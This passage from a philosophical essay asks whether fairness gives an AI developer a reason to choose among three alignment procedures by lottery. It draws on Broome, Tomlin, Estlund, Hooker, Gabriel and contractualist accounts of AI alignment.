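If nobody has a claim to the use of A, B or C, the developer can't defend a draw as a way of treating claims equally. But people often call a lottery fair without thinking about claims. When a shop raffles off a bicycle, none of the customers has a claim to it, and the owner could have kept it or given it to his nephew. People would still distinguish a fair raffle from one rigged for the nephew. So either fairness doesn't depend on claims, or the raffle is fair in a sense other than Broome's.

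### The argument that fairness is empty without claims

If Broome's theory is right, there seems to be a short argument that fairness gives the developer no reason to hold a draw:

1. Fairness requires people to satisfy claims in proportion to their strength, and it requires nothing else.
2. Nobody has a claim to the use of A, B or C, or to what using it would bring.
3. So either every choice the developer could make meets the requirement, or the requirement doesn't apply to her choice.
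4. In neither case does the requirement favor one choice over another.
5. So fairness gives her no reason to prefer a draw to simply using A.

The third step leaves two possibilities open because it isn't obvious whether a requirement is met or simply doesn't apply when there is nothing for it to govern. Suppose a library requires its users to return their books by Friday. Someone who has borrowed nothing has arguably followed this rule, since she has no late books, or perhaps the rule doesn't apply to her. Either way, it gives her no reason to go to the library.

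The algebra has the same ambiguity. We can write Broome's condition for any two people i and j as s_i × w_j = s_j × w_i, where w is the strength of a person's claim and s is how far it is satisfied. If all the strengths are zero, both sides are zero whatever people get, so every division satisfies the condition. But s was the fraction a person receives of what she has a claim to. If no one has a claim, that fraction is undefined, and on this reading the condition has no meaning.

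When no one has a claim, it is more natural to say that the question of fairness doesn't arise than that every choice is fair. Nobody praises Broome's diner for being fair to the restaurants. And if every choice were fair, a developer who took a bribe to use A would be perfectly fair, which is a strange thing to say about her.

Even if the argument succeeds, the developer might still want a draw for its sanitizing effect. But anyone who grants that no one has a claim and still thinks fairness favors the draw has to reject the argument's first step.

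### Tomlin's objections

Tomlin questions that step. In Broome's theory, the business of fairness is "to mediate between the conflicting claims of different people", so there have to be claims before fairness has anything to do. Tomlin argues that five doubtful consequences follow:

- Fairness can't help determine who should have which claims.
- Nobody can use fairness to evaluate how claims are distributed.
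- Fairness can't guide people in handing out claims, or goods that they don't owe to anyone.
- Nobody can have a claim to be treated fairly.
- Treating someone unfairly doesn't wrong her.

An inheritance law shows why the first two are troubling. If a legislature decides that only sons can inherit, Broome's theory can determine how to divide an estate too small to cover what each son was promised. But it can't explain what is unfair about leaving out the daughters unless they already had a moral claim to inherit. Tomlin grants that we may sometimes *discover* what claims people have by asking what would be fair. His objection is about whether claims explain fairness or the reverse.

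The last two consequences are less obvious. Giving the kidney to Carla without a coin toss leaves Karl's claim to it unsatisfied, but so does a coin toss that he loses. If the doctor also wrongs him by not tossing the coin, she must have owed him fair treatment as well as the kidney. But she would then have to satisfy the patients' claims to fair treatment proportionally too, and she could do that by treating both equally unfairly, which can't be what anyone intended.

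Broome wrote in *Weighing Goods* (1991) that unfairness is "plainly an individual harm". Hooker doubts this. He adapts an example from David McCarthy, in which you choose between two similar lives purely out of self-interest. One has slightly more pleasure, friendship and achievement, but in it someone treats you unfairly in a small way. Hooker thinks you would be better off with the life with the unfairness. He may be right, but unfairness could still be a wrong. Someone who secretly reads your diary wrongs you even if your life never gets worse as a result.

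Tomlin also discusses a divorced father who leaves his younger daughter out of a trip to the zoo. The girl next door doesn't go either, but only the daughter seems to have a complaint. Broome once considered whether everyone might have an equal claim to good, though he was very skeptical of the idea. Tomlin points out that this wouldn't explain the difference, because the girl next door would have the same claim. The daughter must have some further claim. It might be a claim, based on equality, to have certain things if her sister gets them. Or it might be a claim to fair treatment, in which case the father treats both girls unfairly but wrongs only his daughter.

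### Claims, windfalls and options that affect nobody

Tomlin's objections don't bear equally on every choice that someone could make by lottery.

| Situation | Example | What Broome's theory implies | Whether Tomlin's objections apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| People have claims | Karl, Carla and one kidney | The doctor should treat the claims equally | Yes, about whether she owes the patients fairness itself |
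| Nobody has a claim, but someone will get a windfall | An aunt has one spare concert ticket and two nieces | Fairness gives her no guidance | Yes, because fairness seems relevant to goods she doesn't owe |
| Nobody gains or loses | A shopper picks one of two identical cans | Fairness gives her no guidance | No |

The aunt doesn't owe either niece a ticket, and she could sell it or go to the concert herself. Still, if she gives it to one niece because that niece phoned first, many people would feel that the other had a grievance. Hardly anyone feels this about Wu's donor, who gives both lottery tickets to one charity. So it is too simple to say that fairness always applies to windfalls, but hard to believe that it never does.

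A defender of Broome could say that each niece has a *conditional* claim to equal treatment if her aunt gives the other something, even though neither has a claim to a ticket. This fits the cases well, since the charities have no such claim on the donor. However, it concedes much of what Tomlin wants. If the niece's claim exists because leaving her out would be unfair, then fairness explains the claim and can't consist in satisfying claims that people already had. To avoid this, the defender would have to base the claim on something else, such as the aunt's duty to love her nieces equally.

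If the no-claim view is right, the developer's choice is like the aunt's. Using A would give the 70 something they had no claim to, and the other 30 would go without it. Tomlin's third objection is therefore compatible with a draw being fairer than a direct choice, even though nobody has a claim to any procedure. It doesn't show that a draw is fairer, because Tomlin is criticizing only one theory of fairness. Defending the draw would require another theory that covers windfalls and a reason to think that theory favors lotteries.

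None of the five objections applies to procedures considered simply as methods, because Tomlin's doubts are about people who receive goods, lack claims or suffer wrongs. If A, B and C would lead the AI to do the same things, nobody would gain or lose from the choice, so the developer could not be unfair in making it, just as the shopper cannot be unfair in taking a can.

### Unfair or merely not fair

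Estlund thinks people expect fairness in too many situations. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), he imagines giving five dollars to one beggar and nothing to the next. This is obviously not fair, but he asks whether it is *unfair*. We tend to call anything unfair if it could have been fair and wasn't. Because calling something unfair is a criticism, this habit seems to make fairness a duty wherever it is possible. Estlund doesn't think the way we talk should settle whether we have that duty. A father who saves his drowning son instead of a drowning stranger doesn't obviously need to show that his choice met some standard of fairness.

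*Estlund on Non-Fairness* (2008), a blog post that quotes this passage with approval, adds the example of choosing which of two needy strangers to help, and denies that anyone has to flip a coin. One reader objected that even ardent supporters of fairness presumably treat it as a reason that other reasons can outweigh. The blogger replied that Estlund's point goes further, because it isn't obvious that a lack of fairness counts against an act at all. Broome would save five people instead of one and accept that doing so is somewhat unfair, whereas on Estlund's view a lack of fairness may not count against the father's choice.

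Broome and Estlund can agree about the beggars. If a passerby owes neither beggar five dollars, neither has a claim to it, and Broome's theory gives no reason to divide the money or toss a coin. But if a charity had given her the money to share among the people begging on that street, it would be unfair to give it all to the first one she met, even though the act would look the same to an onlooker.

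Estlund also has an account of when fairness becomes important. He describes a group deciding whether to hike to the other side of an island. If everyone knew the hike was a good idea, they would go. If they didn't know but agreed on an expert, they could ask the expert, and without an expert they could send scouts. They fall back on a procedure that is fair in itself only when they can't agree on the right answer or on any way of finding it.

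The developer may have run out of reasons to prefer one procedure. People disagree about whether solitary reflection is better than discussion, and they have no expert everyone trusts and no scouts to send. But Estlund adds that people fall back on fairness because they still accept that everyone counts equally. The diner who can't decide between two restaurants has also run out of reasons, but that doesn't give him a duty to be fair to the restaurants.

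Saunders replies to Estlund that a society's basic institutions are different from a private gift. The passerby is giving away her own money, but nobody may run the courts or the tax system as if they owned them. Whether the developer has to be fair therefore depends on whether her choice is more like making a private gift or running a basic institution.

Gabriel (2022) argues in *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence* that some AI systems are already part of what John Rawls called the *basic structure*, the system of major institutions that assigns people's rights and divides the benefits of cooperation. Courts use algorithms to help decide who gets bail, governments use them to decide who gets welfare, and banks use them to decide who gets a mortgage.

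Gabriel gives two reasons for applying principles of justice to such systems. Without regulation, many separate decisions could together make people so unequal that they lose their equal standing as citizens. The systems also profoundly affect people's prospects in life. He argues that a company therefore can't justify using them in these settings by appealing only to its own goals. It has to offer a public rationale, test the systems beforehand and explain in ordinary language how well they work.

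He is writing about systems that carry out public functions, not about idealizing values. But an AI that used the result of A to decide what happened to a society's land and institutions would surely be part of its basic structure. An AI that recommended films according to its users' idealized tastes would not be, and its developer could pick a procedure much as the passerby picks a beggar.

This is a problem for the view that a lottery can be fair when no one has a claim. The more the AI resembles a government, the stronger the case that its developer must be fair. But power over people is also the most plausible source of claims against the developer. Gabriel himself describes citizens as entitled to explanations from the institutions that shape their lives. Saunders's reply may therefore show only that someone has a claim whenever fairness is important.

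Being on the institutional side doesn't commit the developer to a lottery either. Courts have to be fair to both parties, but they don't decide verdicts by lot. Gabriel's principles of justice would require her to protect basic liberties and pay particular attention to the worst off, which might rule out a procedure on the shortlist. If all three procedures satisfied these principles equally well, she would still have to decide how to choose among them.

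### A fair device

"Fair" also has uses that don't require anyone to have a claim. A coin is fair if it is equally likely to land on either side, even if nobody ever tosses it.

For a draw among three procedures, this kind of fairness requires each to have a 1/3 chance. An unloaded six-sided die will do, with two faces for each procedure. Even a loaded die can give equal chances if the developer uses a version of a trick that the mathematician John von Neumann described in 1951. She throws the die three times, and if each procedure comes up once, she uses the one that came up first. Otherwise she starts again.

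Suppose the die gives A a 0.4 chance and B and C 0.3 each. The chance of getting A, then B, then C is 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.036. The other five orders contain the same three numbers, so each also has a 0.036 chance. Since each procedure comes first in two of the six orders, all three are equally likely to win. A round of three throws succeeds with probability 6 × 0.036 = 0.216, so she would need between four and five rounds on average.

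Fairness in this sense gives her no reason to hold a draw, just as a scale's accuracy gives her no reason to start weighing things. It also doesn't settle which odds she should use, because a device could deliver chances of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 just as reliably.

Estlund thinks a procedure is purely fair if it is blind to every feature of the people involved, so that the result would have been the same whatever they were like. A uniform draw passes this test, but Estlund points out that a rule tying the decision to the weather would pass too. So a procedure can be purely fair without giving equal chances, or even being a lottery. For example, the developer could use A if it rains on Tuesday and B if it doesn't, even in a desert where B is almost certain to be chosen.

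Hooker describes a case in which someone might wrongly think that fairness calls for a coin toss. Two patients need the same treatment, and one of them is disabled. Hooker supposes that fairness favors treating the disabled patient, who has probably had a worse life, but that the other patient would benefit more. A doctor who can't decide which consideration is stronger might toss a coin. Fairness doesn't call for the toss, because it already favors the disabled patient. The toss only ends the doctor's indecision, and it would work just as well for a developer who can't decide between the advantages of A and B.

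### Keeping to the announced rules

Hooker calls the consistent and impartial application of rules *formal fairness*. In his example, a sport bans any competitor who bets against their own team. Officials ban three people for doing this, then let a fourth off because he is popular. Whatever we think of the rule, this is unfair to the other three.

To be formally fair, the developer would have to announce the shortlist, the odds and the method of drawing, and then keep to them. She couldn't throw the die again just because she disliked the result. If she excluded C for a fault that A shared, she would be applying her standards inconsistently.

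Some departures from past rules matter very little. Hooker imagines a man complaining to his grandfather that the law once gave a husband his wife's property but no longer does. The law treated the two men differently, but fairness between husbands and wives matters far more. Similarly, if the developer discovered just before the draw that C would deprive people of basic liberties, she should remove it even though she had announced it as a candidate.

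Formal fairness also has little value if the rule is bad enough. Hooker points out that a business club can consistently exclude Jews, and that this consistency does not justify the rule. A developer would likewise be formally fair if she announced a 98% chance for her favorite procedure and then ran the draw as promised.

So formal fairness governs how the developer runs a draw, but not whether she holds one. She would be just as consistent if she announced that she would use the procedure with the shortest description and then did so. People accept both kinds of rule in sports. Broome thinks a coin toss is the fair way to decide which player starts a match in the better position, even if more people would be happy to see one player win than the other. Hooker replies that in professional basketball the team with the best record plays more playoff games at home, and that this is no less fair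 than a coin toss.

Even formal fairness seems to need claimants. A librarian who shelves every book alphabetically except one is inconsistent, but no one would think she had treated the other books unfairly. The three banned competitors can complain because they are people who were subject to the same rule.

The raffle suggests how such complaints can arise where nobody had a claim before. The shop didn't owe anyone a bicycle, but once it has sold tickets on the understanding that each has an equal chance, it owes the buyers an honest draw and the winner the bicycle. The developer's announcement could have a similar effect. If she promised the 100 people that she would use whichever procedure won, and then used A after C won, the ten people whose views C favors could reasonably say she had cheated them.

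By holding a lottery, the developer can create new claims to an honest draw and to the use of the winning procedure. These claims can't be her reason for announcing the lottery, just as a shop's duty to its ticket holders isn't why it decided to hold a raffle.

### A choice that she can justify to everyone

A decision can also be fair in the sense that the person making it can justify it impartially to everyone it affects. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) describes a contractualist approach of this kind. Designers would align AI with principles that people could agree on despite their different values, and these principles would have authority because the agreement was fair and impartial. An AI that exercised power over people would also have to be legitimate.

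Baum and Steingrüber argue that when nobody can be sure which values are right, moral theory can't fully justify giving an AI one set of values. Designers might therefore turn to democratic approaches, which try to provide a political justification instead. Baum and Steingrüber are not confident that these approaches succeed, since aligning an AI could still mean coercing people illegitimately.

They also warn against confusing a technique with the decision about what it should implement. In constitutional AI, for example, a written list of principles guides an AI's training, but either experts or the affected public could write the list. A lottery is also a technique. The same die could be used to choose among procedures that a few engineers liked or among procedures that the 100 people had approved.

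To justify a draw impartially, the developer would therefore need reasons for the shortlist, the odds and the decision not to wait, as well as for using a die. She would have to be able to offer those reasons to both the ten and the 70. The fact that she thinks best alone might explain why she likes A, but it wouldn't give anyone else a reason to live under A's result.

This sense of "fair" can sometimes support a lottery. If the developer uses A because she finds the case for solitary reflection slightly stronger, she has to defend that judgment to people who trust only discussion. If she draws lots, she can tell everyone that her preference played no part. But the 70 could answer that a uniform draw ignores how many people each procedure suits, so they may find the draw no easier to accept than the others would find A.

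There may also be an option that everyone prefers to a lottery. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* mentions agreements to compensate people for harm. If the 30 would accept A in return for a guaranteed part of what they wanted, the developer could use A without a lottery and justify that choice to all 100 people.

Hooker warns that "fair" can become so broad that it means no more than "morally right". Suppose some medicine would benefit you more than me. In the broad sense, it seems fair for you to have it. If my mother gave it to me, it may be fair for me to keep it, and if you need it because I carelessly injured you, the answer may change again. In each case, "fair" describes whatever the strongest moral reasons support. If the developer uses the word this way, she can't justify the draw by calling it fair, because she has to know that the draw is justified before she can call it fair.

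Impartial justification is a narrower idea, but it may reintroduce claimants. If the developer owes everyone a justification, as Gabriel argues, then each of the 100 people has a claim to one. This claim differs from Karl's claim to the kidney because the developer can give all 100 people the same good explanation. She therefore doesn't need to ration justifications by lot, and she owes people a draw only if she couldn't justify choosing in any other way.
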